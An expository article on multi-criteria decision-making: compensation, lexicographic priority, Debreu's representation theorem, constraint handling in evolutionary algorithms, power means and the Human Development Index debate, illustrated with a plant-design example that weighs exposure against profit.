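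For this reason, Bouyssou and Pirlot instead describe concordance rules by sorting pairs of levels on an attribute into classes. Two pairs belong to the same class if replacing one with the other never changes the result of a comparison. They prove that a rule based on concordance alone has at most three classes per attribute, which correspond to an advantage, no difference and a disadvantage. *Further results on concordance relations* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2006) refines a similar characterisation for rules that, like ELECTRE I, build an "at least as good as" relation.

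A veto raises the maximum to five by adding very large advantages and very large disadvantages, but only the disadvantages have any additional effect. A design with far lower exposure than its rival can block the rival, but it gets no more credit towards its own majority than if its exposure were only slightly lower.

In an additive score, an attribute with n levels can have up to n(n − 1) + 1 classes, which is 91 for ten levels. The three exposures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6 give seven classes: differences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in either direction, and no difference.

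Bouyssou and Pirlot tentatively propose measuring how much compensation a method permits by its number of classes, using the attribute with the most classes and the preferences that produce the most. Such a scale was apparently the ultimate aim of *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* in 1986, and a reviewer at the time judged it far from being reached. The number measures how finely a method can distinguish differences, which is not quite the same as whether a gain can offset a loss. Additive scores rank high on the scale, but on a finite list they can also reproduce a lexicographic order, which permits no offsetting. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore take the maximum.

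### When no score can express a strict priority

On a continuous range of options, additive scores lose this ability, and so does every other score. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order on the plane, where options are pairs of real numbers and the first number has priority. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, proves it in a few lines:

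1. Suppose there were such a function u, with higher values for better options. For every real number a, the option (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). The interval between these two values has a positive length.
2. If b is greater than a, the option (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), because the first number has priority. So u(b, 1) is greater than u(a, 2), and the whole interval for b lies above the whole interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
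3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Choose one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, the chosen numbers are all different, and every real number a now has a rational number of its own.
4. This is impossible. The rational numbers can be written out in an endless list, and the real numbers cannot, so there are too few rationals to go round.

The proof makes no assumption about the form of u, so it rules out curved penalties, very large coefficients and discontinuous scores as well as weighted sums.

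The argument fails at the last step for a finite list because a finite number of intervals needs only a finite number of rationals. The firm can number its options from worst to best. Dean extends this to any set whose members can be listed one after another by giving each new option a number between those of its neighbours in the ranking, which is always possible because another number lies between any two. The method fails on the plane because no list includes every point.

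For designs A, B and C, even the ordinary penalty is enough. With a coefficient of 40 on the violation, it ranks them B, A, C, the same order as comparing violations first. But as in the previous section, adding design D would overturn this result.

A score that limits the contribution of profit avoids this problem. Suppose the firm records exposure to one decimal place and uses

score = profit/(profit + 10) − 10 × violation.

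The profit term is never below 0 and never reaches 1, while each additional 0.1 of violation subtracts 1, so no profit can make up for the smallest recorded difference in violation. When violations are equal, the more profitable design scores higher. The score therefore matches the lexicographic order for every possible profit. If the firm began recording exposure to two decimal places, a difference of 0.01 would subtract only 0.1, which some profits would offset, so the coefficient would have to rise to 100. Each further decimal place requires a coefficient ten times as large, and if exposure can take any value, no coefficient is large enough.

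Recorded data have a limited number of decimal places, so Debreu's theorem never prevents a firm from scoring an actual list. But under the theorem, a strict priority over continuous quantities must remain a sequence of separate comparisons, and algorithms for such problems usually treat it that way. The theorem also matters under uncertainty, because ordinary expected utility averages a single number over the possible outcomes.

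### Barring compensation on one attribute only

Fishburn's theorem concerns preferences that permit no compensation on any attribute. A firm that only wants to stop profit from offsetting a violation has no reason to treat profit and water use the same way.

*Noncompensatory and generalized noncompensatory preference structures* (Bouyssou and Vansnick, 1986) relaxed Fishburn's condition to allow vetoes. In its generalised structures, two comparisons with the same pattern of advantages may differ only in that the firm prefers x to y but has no preference between z and w. A very large disadvantage can therefore cancel a preference that the pattern would otherwise support. The remaining attributes can still outweigh one another, but only by their combined importance, not by the size of their differences.

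Bouyssou and Pirlot object that the relaxed condition is too permissive because it also lets several moderately large disadvantages jointly block a preference, whereas a veto comes from a single attribute. Bouyssou and Vansnick had to add axioms to exclude such combinations, which Bouyssou and Pirlot call rather ad hoc. The approach also has the problem with the margin ε, because it starts from Fishburn's definition.

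*On a generalisation of concordance* describes a simpler rule of this type for comparing candidates' grades. One candidate is better than another if most of the grades are in their favour and they are not worse in certain key classes, such as management science. Good grades elsewhere cannot make up for a lower grade in a key class. As with TACTIC, the rule may leave two candidates unranked. Faculty members who reason this way would not call such candidates equal, because their strengths are completely different.

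The plant's owners can go further and allow full compensation among all attributes except the violation. Suppose they compare violations first and break ties with the score profit − water use. If A uses 4 units of water, it scores 6 and B scores 5, so they build A. If B's profit rose from 14 to 16, it would score 7, and they would build B instead. They would not build C at any profit while A or B was available. This ranking is a weak order, and each attribute can have any number of levels. The choice between A and B depends on how much more B earns, so the ranking is not noncompensatory in Fishburn's sense and his conclusion does not apply.

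## How is a lexicographic problem solved, and what does strict priority cost?

A firm can solve a lexicographic problem by optimising one objective at a time. It finds the best attainable value of the objective with the highest priority, adds a constraint that keeps the objective at that value, and optimises the next objective among the options that remain. With objectives f₁, …, fₖ to maximise, in order of priority, stage i is

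maximise fᵢ(x) subject to fⱼ(x) ≥ zⱼ for every j < i,

where zⱼ is the best value found at stage j. The firm stops when it runs out of objectives or when only one option remains. It also has to stop if a stage has no best value, for example because profit can grow without bound.

For the plant, this gives the same choices as in the previous section. If the violation has priority, the first stage keeps A and B, and the second picks B. If exposure itself has priority, the first stage keeps only A, so profit does not affect the choice.

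The result is always Pareto-optimal for the objectives on the list. If another option were at least as good on all of them and better on one, it would have been chosen at the stage where it was better. This guarantee doesn't cover objectives left off the list. For example, B could still tie with the earlier design that had the same profit and an exposure of 0.9, unless the firm adds exposure as a third objective.

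*Linear Lexicographic Optimization* (Isermann, 1982) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle all the objectives together instead of solving a separate problem for each.

### Tolerances

Strict priority leaves little for the later stages to decide, so a modeller may let each stage give up a small amount of the earlier objectives. Stage i then requires fⱼ(x) ≥ zⱼ − τⱼ, where the tolerance τⱼ has the same units as fⱼ. With priority on exposure, the tolerance decides which plant the firm builds:

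| Tolerance on exposure | Highest exposure allowed | Design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | C |

A tolerance is added to the lowest available exposure, so the limit it sets depends on which designs are available. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and someone adds a design with no profit and an exposure of 0.5. The highest exposure allowed falls to 0.7, which rules out A and B, and the firm builds the unprofitable design. Removing a design can also change the choice. With a tolerance of 0.6, the firm allows exposures up to 1.4 and builds B. If A becomes unavailable, the lowest exposure rises to 1.0, so the firm allows exposures up to 1.6 and builds C.

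Measuring every design against the best one avoids cycles. Cycles can arise when the firm applies a tolerance to each pair separately, as in the earlier example, where it ignored differences in exposure of up to 0.15.

A tolerance on the violation is steadier, because zero violation means the same thing whatever is on the list. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) describes such a rule by Takahama and co-authors. If two candidates both have a total violation of at most ε, or have equal violations, the one with the better objective value wins. Otherwise the one with the smaller violation wins. At ε = 0 this is the lexicographic order, and at ε = ∞ only the objective counts. With a single constraint, the rule is equivalent to raising the limit by ε and then giving priority to reducing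 any violation of the raised limit. At ε = 0.6 the firm would build C. An algorithm can start with a large ε and shrink it to zero, so that the final comparison uses the original limit.

### Preemptive goal programming

Goal programming, which Charnes and Cooper developed in the 1950s, replaces "as much as possible" with a target for each quantity. The modeller writes

quantity + shortfall − excess = target,

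where the shortfall and the excess are never negative, and minimises whichever of the two is unwanted. In the preemptive version, the goals have strict priorities, and the modeller minimises the unwanted deviations in sequence.

Suppose the firm's first goal is an exposure of no more than 1.0 and its second is a profit of at least 12. The unwanted deviations are:

| Design | Excess exposure | Profit shortfall |
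| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 |

B wins. The excess exposure is simply the violation, so a firm that puts this goal first is giving priority to the violation.

If the profit target is easy to reach, the goal program can select a design with less profit than necessary. A design with a profit of 12 and an exposure of 1.0 would also meet both goals, so it would tie with B, and the firm might build it and give up 2 units of profit without any benefit. Setting the profit target out of reach, at 50 for example, prevents this. B then falls short by 36 and the other design by 38, and the goal program gives the same answer as the sequential method.

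### When can weights reproduce the order?

Many modellers would rather solve one problem than several, and put a large weight M on the objective with priority:

maximise M × f₁(x) + f₂(x).

A finite M gives the lexicographic solution if, for every option that is worse than this solution on f₁, M exceeds the option's gain on f₂ divided by its loss on f₁.

On a finite list, the ratio has a largest value, so a large enough M exists (the bound G/d from the section on large penalties is a cautious estimate of it). A finite M also exists for linear problems, even though they have infinitely many options. *Preemptive and Nonpreemptive Multi-Objective Programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) proves that for any linear lexicographic problem, some set of weights gives a weighted sum with the same solutions. *Equivalent Weights for Lexicographic Multi-Objective Programs* (Sherali, 1982) covers how to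 characterise and compute such weights for linear and discrete problems.

The plant example shows why linearity helps. If the firm has many sites and builds C at a share s of them and A at the rest, the average exposure is 0.8 + 0.8s and the average profit is 10 + 20s. If low average exposure has priority, the firm chooses s = 0. Any other mixture adds 20s of profit and 0.8s of exposure, a ratio of 25 for every s, so any M above 25 also gives s = 0. In a larger linear problem the ratio varies, but at least one solution is a corner of the permitted region, and a region defined by finitely many linear constraints has finitely many corners.

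This is consistent with Debreu's theorem that no score can reproduce the whole lexicographic order on the plane, because the weighted sum only has to put the right options first. It may rank the others differently from the lexicographic order, and a new option may require a larger M.

Smooth problems can have no working weight. Let f₁(x) = −x² and f₂(x) = x, with x between 0 and 1. The first objective is highest at x = 0 and nowhere else, so the lexicographic solution is 0. The weighted sum is −Mx² + x, and its slope, 1 − 2Mx, is zero at x = 1/(2M). For any M of at least 1/2, this point lies in the interval and is the maximum:

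| M | Best x | First objective | Second objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.01 |

The best x never reaches 0, even though the problem is convex. Compared with x = 0, an option x gains x on the second objective and loses x² on the first, so the ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches 0. This happens because the first objective has zero slope at its maximum, just as a quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit.

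The sequential method has a milder form of the same difficulty. Numerical solvers accept small errors in constraints, and a tolerance of τ on the first objective allows x to reach √τ in the second stage. With τ = 10⁻⁶, x moves to 0.001. Neither this error nor the one for M = 50 matters much if the modeller only needs the first objective to be nearly optimal, but a modeller who looks at x itself, or at the second objective, may find the discrepancy surprisingly large.

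More objectives need more extreme weights. Suppose every objective runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The smallest step on the first objective must outweigh the full range of all the others, so the second weight must be less than a hundredth of the first, the third less than a hundredth of the second, and so on. With ten objectives, the weights span at least 18 orders of magnitude, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits.

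In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming Using Grossone Methodology*, Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018) avoid large numbers by giving the first objective a weight of 1, the second an infinitesimal weight and the third the square of that infinitesimal. No finite gain on a lower objective can then outweigh a finite loss on a higher one, so a single score can express strict priority if it doesn't have to be a real number. They adapt the simplex method to a computer that can do arithmetic with such quantities.

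### What strict priority costs

Under strict priority, lower objectives count only when options tie on the higher ones, and ties may be rare. Suppose the firm has 100 designs, whose exposures are independent and equally likely to be any of 80 values, from 0.81 to 1.60 in steps of 0.01. If exposure has priority, profit affects the choice about half the time. If the firm starts recording a third decimal place, there are 800 possible values, and profit affects the choice only about 6% of the time. Profit then has almost no influence because exposure is measured more precisely, not because anyone decided that profit should matter less.

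Under strict priority, a trivial gain on a higher objective also outweighs any loss on a lower one, as the previous section showed. If the higher objective is the size of the violation, this doesn't happen between designs that meet the limit, because they all have zero violation. It still happens between designs that exceed the limit, where a violation of 0.600 is preferred to one of 0.601 however much worse the design is on the lower objectives.

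Measurement error can then decide which design the firm builds. B's exposure is exactly at the limit of 1.0, so if the instrument is as likely to read high as low, half of all readings put B over the limit. Each time, the firm builds A and gives up 4 units of profit. Averaging many readings doesn't help, since the average is also above 1.0 half the time. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, a tolerance of 0.05 cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting B to about 0.6%, but a design with a true exposure of 1.05 then passes half the time.

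When exposure itself has priority, keeping designs far from the limit doesn't prevent mistakes, because measurement error can reverse any close comparison. Suppose two designs have true exposures of 0.90 and 0.91, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The firm will pick the more hazardous design about 44% of the time, even if the other earns far more.

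When no option meets all the limits, the order of priority can determine which one is chosen. Suppose the owners also require a profit of at least 20. None of the three designs meets both limits, so a firm that rejects every design that violates a limit builds nothing. A firm that ranks the limits builds B, which falls 6 short on profit, if exposure comes first, and C if profit does. A firm that listed its two limits without ranking them would still have to decide which comes first.

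The firm could instead add the violations together, but it would need an exchange rate between them. If it divides each violation by its limit, B's profit shortfall is 6/20, or 0.3, and C's excess exposure is 0.6/1.0, or 0.6, so it chooses B. If it divides the profit shortfall by 5 instead, B's figure rises to 1.2 and it chooses C. Profit above 20 still cannot offset excess exposure, but a smaller violation of one limit can now compensate for a larger violation of the other.

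### The case for explicit trade-offs

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Keeney and Raiffa consider lexicographic orders administratively convenient but rarely appropriate. They prefer to ask decision-makers directly how much of one objective they would give up for more of another.

Their case is strong even against an owner who cares a great deal about safety. An owner who would refuse to give up the plant's entire profit to reduce exposure from 0.800 to 0.799 has a finite substitution rate, despite having said that safety comes first. Explicit trade-offs allow that rate to be as high as the owner likes, but the owner can't consistently claim that no amount of profit is worth any amount of exposure.

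Strict priority can also work against its own purpose. A firm that gives absolute priority to reducing exposure would spend its last unit of money to remove the last thousandth of a unit of exposure. That money might have protected the same workers from fire or falls, which the model leaves out. With an explicit exchange rate between money and exposure, the firm could see that it was paying a lot for very little safety and spend the money where it would prevent more harm.

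Giving priority only to the amount by which exposure exceeds the limit answers much of this objection. Exposures of 0.800 and 0.799 both meet the limit, so the owner is free to choose the more profitable design. A critic can still ask whether the owner should reject a design with an exposure of 1.001, just over the limit of 1.0, if it would increase profit a thousandfold. The owner has a good reason to reject it if the limit marks a legal requirement or a jump in harm, but not if 1.0 is just a round number.

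A tolerance is a weaker answer to the critic. If the firm ignores violations below 0.01, the critic can ask about a violation of 0.011. Wherever the firm sets the tolerance, a very small difference in violation will decide some choice between options with very different profits. A tolerance is easier to defend as an allowance for measurement error than as a statement of what the firm values.

Thresholds can also relax strict priority by ending an objective's priority once it is good enough. Jakob and Blume use thresholds in the cascaded weighted sum, which they have applied since 1990 to planning collision-free movements for industrial robots. Each objective has a weight and a priority, and all but those with the lowest priority have a threshold. At first, only the objectives with the highest priority add to the score. When all of them pass their thresholds, the objectives with the next-highest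 priority count too. If one later falls below its threshold, the objectives with lower priority stop counting.

To apply this to the plant, rescale both quantities so that the best value on the list is 1 and the worst is 0. Give exposure first priority, a threshold at 1.0 and a weight of 0.3, and give profit a weight of 0.7:

| Design | Exposure score | Profit score | Plain weighted sum | Cascaded weighted sum |
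| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

C fails the exposure threshold, so its profit does not count and B is chosen. Between A and B, profit and exposure trade off at a fixed rate, as Keeney and Raiffa would recommend.

The cascade is not always strict. Suppose two safety objectives share first priority, each with a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, and profit has a weight of 0.2. A design that scores 0.6 on both safety objectives and 0.5 on profit has a total of 0.58. A second design scores 0.49 and 1.0 on the safety objectives. It fails one threshold and gets no credit for profit, but it still ranks higher, with a total of 0.596. A high score on one objective can therefore make up for a failure on another in the same group. A modeller who wants strict priority has to compare the number of satisfied groups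 before comparing the totals.

Keeney and Raiffa's objection is convincing against strict priority on a quantity that varies continuously, since few people would accept the trades such priority requires. The objection succeeds against priority on the violation of a limit only where that limit is arbitrary.

### Feasible candidates first

Evolutionary algorithms provide experimental evidence on a different cost of strict priority, its effect on the search for good options. Researchers in this field call a candidate feasible if it meets every constraint. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, proposes three rules for comparing candidates in pairs:

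- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Deb's method compares candidates lexicographically, with priority on the violation, except that the objective doesn't break ties between infeasible candidates. No comparison uses both the objective and the violation, so the method needs no penalty coefficient and doesn't have to calculate the objective value of an infeasible candidate. But it adds up the normalised violations, so a smaller violation of one constraint can still offset a larger violation of another. Jakob and Blume describe an extension to several objectives, in which Pareto dominance decides between feasible candidates.

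Deb tested the rules on nine problems, with 50 runs on each. In one problem, the feasible region is a thin crescent that covers about 0.7% of the search space. The minimum objective value is 13.59 with the constraints and zero without them. With Deb's rules, every run found a feasible solution, and 58% of the runs came within 1% of the optimum. An older method by Powell and Skolnick also ranks feasible candidates first, but it compares infeasible ones on the objective plus a penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it found no feasible solution in 11 of the 50 runs. In one of those runs, the population settled at an infeasible point with a value of 0.417, close to the unconstrained minimum. Both methods used the same genetic algorithm, so the comparison is a fair test of the rules.

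The results for a welded beam are harder to interpret. Deb minimised the beam's cost subject to five constraints, and the best known cost was 2.381. He first used a conventional penalty in a genetic algorithm that codes each variable in binary. With a coefficient of 1, three of the 50 runs came within 10% of the best known cost, and 13 found no feasible solution. With larger coefficients, all 50 runs found feasible solutions, but in most runs the best one cost over 50% more than the best known. Deb then applied the new rules and also switched to storing variables as ordinary numbers. All 50 runs eventually came within 0.1% of the best known cost.

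However, when Deb combined the new rules with binary coding, no run came within 50% of the best known cost. The best result was 3.82 and the median was 8.90. The change in coding and the accompanying search operators must therefore account for much of the improvement.

Strict priority can also make the search converge too early. The first feasible candidate beats every infeasible one, however poor its objective value, so its descendants can take over the population before the algorithm has found anything better. Deb saw this with large penalties and added niching to his own method to counter it. Under niching, two feasible candidates compete only if they are close together, which keeps different parts of the feasible region represented.

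On a problem with seven variables, runs without niching or mutation (random changes to candidates) stalled by about generation 577, and continuing to 5,000 generations did not help. Runs with niching kept improving. According to Rahimi and colleagues, the main criticism of this approach is that diversity is difficult to maintain.

### Letting violations pass during the search

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, relax the priority during the search. They start from the switching point, the penalty coefficient at which two neighbouring candidates in the ranking change places, which is 26.7 for B and C. A coefficient below all the switching points in a population has no effect on the ranking, and one above all of them ranks the candidates by violation alone. Useful coefficients lie between the lowest and highest switching points, which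 change with each generation.

Runarsson and Yao therefore drop the coefficient and instead set how often their algorithm compares candidates by objective. The algorithm puts the population in random order, then repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those in the wrong order. If both are feasible, it compares them by objective. Otherwise, it compares them by objective with probability P and by violation the rest of the time. With P = 0, the rule is equivalent to ranking feasible candidates first. With P = 0.45, C would beat B in 45% of their comparisons.

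A small change in P matters because the algorithm makes so many comparisons. Runarsson and Yao analyse a simplified case with the binomial distribution. By their formula, an infeasible candidate that always has the better objective value but the larger violation would win more than half of 200 comparisons about 7% of the time at P = 0.45 and about 22% at P = 0.475.

Runarsson and Yao ran the method 30 times on each of 13 test problems, with at most 350,000 evaluations per run. At P = 0.45, every run reached the optimum on six of the problems. At P = 0, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the results were worse on six problems and about the same on the other seven. Of the six problems with worse results, four have equality constraints, which make the feasible region extremely thin, and a fifth has a feasible region made up of many small, separate spheres. Runarsson and Yao suggest that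 infeasible candidates act as bridges between feasible regions, and a search that always ranks feasible candidates first can't easily use these bridges.

Too much leniency is also harmful. At P = 0.475, the best solutions improved on most problems, but only 6 of 30 runs found any feasible solution to problem g10. All six constraints in g10 hold with equality at the optimum of 7,049.33. Deb's algorithm, which always ranks feasible candidates first, reached 7,060.22 on this problem in its best run, about 0.15% above the optimum. The two algorithms differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Runarsson and Yao got much better results on g10 just by changing a setting that controls how quickly their algorithm adapts its step sizes.

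Stochastic ranking had better best, median, mean and worst results on ten of the 13 problems than a penalty that grows during the search, with both methods using the same evolutionary algorithm. Making the penalty grow faster improved many of its results, but stochastic ranking still did better overall. A growing penalty starts low, so the search first moves towards the unconstrained optimum, which is a poor place to start if the constrained optimum is far away.

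Strict priority did better in a later experiment, in which Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared four techniques on 14 problems whose objective or constraints can change during the run. Deb's rules and the ε rule generally had the lowest errors, and a fixed penalty had the highest on almost every problem. On one problem, Deb's rules came within 0.0001 of the optimum in 74% of the periods between changes, while stochastic ranking never did.

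Stochastic ranking was sometimes faster than Deb's rules, as measured by the number of evaluations divided by the success rate (lower is better). It scored 127 against 261 on one problem, but 4,491 against 4,255 on another.

The error measure somewhat favours strict methods because it substitutes the worst candidate in the population when the best one is infeasible. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues chose it because the usual measure ignores violations and so favoured the lenient techniques. The feasible regions in these problems are also fairly large, often 40% of the search space or more, so the search may have had less need to pass through infeasible solutions than in the problems with equality constraints.

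Stochastic ranking lets the objective offset a violation only during the search. Runarsson and Yao accept only feasible candidates as final solutions and leave infeasible ones out of their published statistics. The plant's engineers could likewise keep working on C but build only a design that meets the limit. Suppose they find that shielding cuts C's exposure to 0.95 and its profit to 25. The modified design meets the limit and earns 11 more than B, and the engineers would have missed it if they had discarded C on the first day. If the shielding fails, the firm can still build B.

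This freedom depends on being able to evaluate the candidates by calculation. If the firm had to run C to evaluate it, workers would face an exposure of 1.6 during the search, whatever the firm built in the end.

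## How much compensation do rules between the extremes allow?

A weighted sum lets one objective offset another at a fixed rate, however badly an option does on either, while a strict priority allows no offset. Many scoring rules lie between the two and permit partial compensation, in which a low score becomes harder to offset as it falls. In the best-known family, the power means, a single number sets the amount of compensation.

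### Power means

Suppose an analyst has scored an option on n criteria, from 0 for the worst value to 1 for the best, with positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1. The power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the weighted power mean is the arithmetic mean, an ordinary weighted sum, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

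For example, one option may be excellent on two of three equally weighted criteria and very poor on the third, while another is moderate on all three.

| Mean | p | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The uneven option ranks first only under the arithmetic mean. The order switches at p ≈ 0.79, so a small step away from full compensation reverses the choice.

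The substitution rate explains why. For a power mean, the gain on x₂ that makes up for losing one unit of x₁ is

s = (w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁)^(1−p).

If x₁ is the uneven option's score of 0.1, x₂/x₁ is 9. Offsetting a small loss on that score requires an equal gain on one of the others under the arithmetic mean, a gain 9 times as large under the geometric mean, and one 81 times as large under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no gain on the other scores can offset the loss.

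*Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005), by Scott and Antonsson, treats the degree of compensation as a separate decision from the weights. The same importance weights can select different designs under different degrees of compensation, so the weights alone don't fully specify an engineer's preferences. If the engineer can choose both, the paper's family of rules can select any Pareto-optimal design, including those that no weighted sum selects.

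Design B is one of those. The previous section rescaled each objective from 0 for the worst value on the list to 1 for the best. On that scale, A scores 1 for exposure and 0 for profit, B scores 0.75 and 0.2, and C scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 for A and C and 0.475 for B. The geometric mean is 0 for A and C and 0.39 for B, so B ranks first.

### How low can a score go?

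The geometric mean rules out compensation only when a score is zero, because the product is then zero. Above zero, the amount of compensation possible depends on how high the other scores can go. If no score can exceed 1, three equally weighted scores can have a geometric mean of 0.6 only if each is at least 0.216, because 0.6³ = 0.216. Without an upper limit, high enough scores elsewhere can offset any positive score. For example, a score of 0.01 still gives a mean of 0.6 if the other two are each about 4.65.

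The harmonic mean does have a floor on an unlimited scale. With three equal weights, it always stays below three times the lowest score, so a mean of 0.6 requires every score to be above 0.2. The table gives the lowest score that is compatible with a mean of 0.6 under equal weights:

| Mean | Three criteria, capped at 1 | Ten criteria, capped at 1 | Three criteria, no cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
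| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.216 | 0.006 | Anything above 0 |
| Harmonic | 0.333 | 0.130 | Anything above 0.2 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With ten criteria, each has a smaller weight, and the floor under the geometric mean almost disappears.

The result also depends on where the analyst puts the zero. B won in the plant example because rescaling gave A and C a zero each. If someone adds a design with no profit and an exposure of 3.4, it becomes the worst on both criteria, and C's exposure score rises from 0 to 0.69. The geometric mean is now 0.83 for C, 0.66 for B and 0.58 for A, so the firm builds C. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the end points of each scale in advance.

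### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses fixed end points for its Human Development Index (HDI), which ranks countries by health, education and income. The index was an arithmetic mean of three scores until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the health scale from 20 to 85 years of life expectancy. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 per head and is logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score.

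Benin, the worked example in the notes, scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Its HDI is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean of the same three scores is 0.525. The difference is small because the scores are fairly close together.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain the change on behalf of the office that produces the index. The old formula gave health the same priority however healthy a country already was. They wanted a rule that allowed limited substitution. For example, education or money can help someone with a disability to communicate, but schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. The geometric mean also has the practical advantage that doubling every country's health score would multiply every total by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. No other power mean has this property.

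Changing the minimum value that is scored as zero changes the ranking, and Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledge that the minimums matter more under the new formula. A country at the minimum on any one indicator would have an HDI of zero. They suggest treating the minimums as subsistence levels, below which a society could not be expected to survive.

UNDP still allows full compensation within education. The education score is the arithmetic mean of two scores, one for the schooling children can expect and one for the schooling adults have had. In Benin, these are 0.578 and 0.213. UNDP defends this method by arguing that many developing countries have little schooling among adults but are eager to get all their children into school.

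Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research group, objected to the prices that the new formula implies. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculates how much extra income per head would make up for one year less of life expectancy. With income Y and life expectancy L, the substitution rate under the geometric mean is

Y × ln(Y / minimum income) / (L − minimum life expectancy).

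With the 2025 end points, the price of a year of life in Benin is about $339 under the geometric mean, compared with $388 under an arithmetic mean. If a country's income is barely above the minimum, the logarithm is close to zero, and so is the price under the geometric mean. If Benin's income were $110 per head, a year of life would be priced at $0.26 under the geometric mean and $11.20 under the arithmetic mean.

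Zimbabwe was in that position in the 2010 index, when the minimum income was $163. Ravallion puts the price of a year of life there at $0.51, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that raised income by $0.52 per head and shortened lives by a year would have improved Zimbabwe's HDI. In the richest countries the price was about $9,000, over 17,000 times as high, although income was only 460 times higher than in Zimbabwe. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

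The geometric mean protects whichever score is closest to zero. In Zimbabwe that was income, so protecting it made health cheap.

Rodríguez, head of research at the HDI's office, replies in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that imperfect substitution automatically gives more weight to a dimension on which a country is far behind, which he considers the point of the change. He also says that the index measures capabilities, not welfare, so the trade-offs describe how much income and health contribute to people's real opportunities to lead the lives they choose. Extra income contributes almost nothing to these opportunities in rich countries, which makes the ratio between rich and poor countries' trade-offs look enormous. In response to the charge that the formula makes Africa look worse, he calculates that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI is 62.3% of the world average, compared with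 64.1% under the old formula.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answers that anyone who rejected the old index for allowing perfect substitution was already judging it by its trade-offs. He also says that imperfect substitution does not require the geometric mean, and recommends an index by Chakravarty. That index averages a fixed power of each score, so it ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with p between 0 and 1. Rodríguez objects that Ravallion, in his version, also drops the logarithm from income without giving an ethical reason.

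Each of them is partly right. Any power mean with p below 1 lowers the price of health as the income score approaches zero, as Rodríguez implies, but the size of the effect depends on p. In the example with an income of $110, keeping the logarithm and setting p to 0.5 gives a price of $1.70 for a year of life, between the $0.26 and the $11.20. The drawback is that a score of zero no longer blocks compensation. With p = 0.5, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have a mean of 0.4.

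Later work has not settled the choice. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* applies Condorcet's pairwise rule and finds substantial changes from the official 2020 ranking. These changes can't all be attributed to compensation, because the rule does not account for the size of differences between countries.

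### The lowest score and leximin

Using the minimum removes the need to decide how steeply the trade-off rate should change, because no gain on another criterion can offset a fall in the lowest score. But the result depends only on that score, so (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) ranks level with (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), although the second option is equal on the first criterion and better on the other two.

Leximin corrects this by comparing the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those tie, and so on. It starts with each option's worst score, whichever criterion that is on, whereas a lexicographic rule always starts with the same criterion. To use leximin, the analyst must therefore treat scores as comparable across criteria, so that 0.5 on exposure is exactly as bad as 0.5 on profit.

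Leximin is as strict as a lexicographic rule. It ranks (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) above (0.30, 1, 1), so a gain of 0.01 on one criterion outweighs a loss of 0.69 on each of the other two. A power mean with equal weights gives the same order only when p is below about −33.5. For any finite set of alternatives with positive scores, a low enough p reproduces the whole leximin ranking. If scores can take any value in a continuous range, no single overall score can reproduce it, for the same reason that none can represent the lexicographic order.

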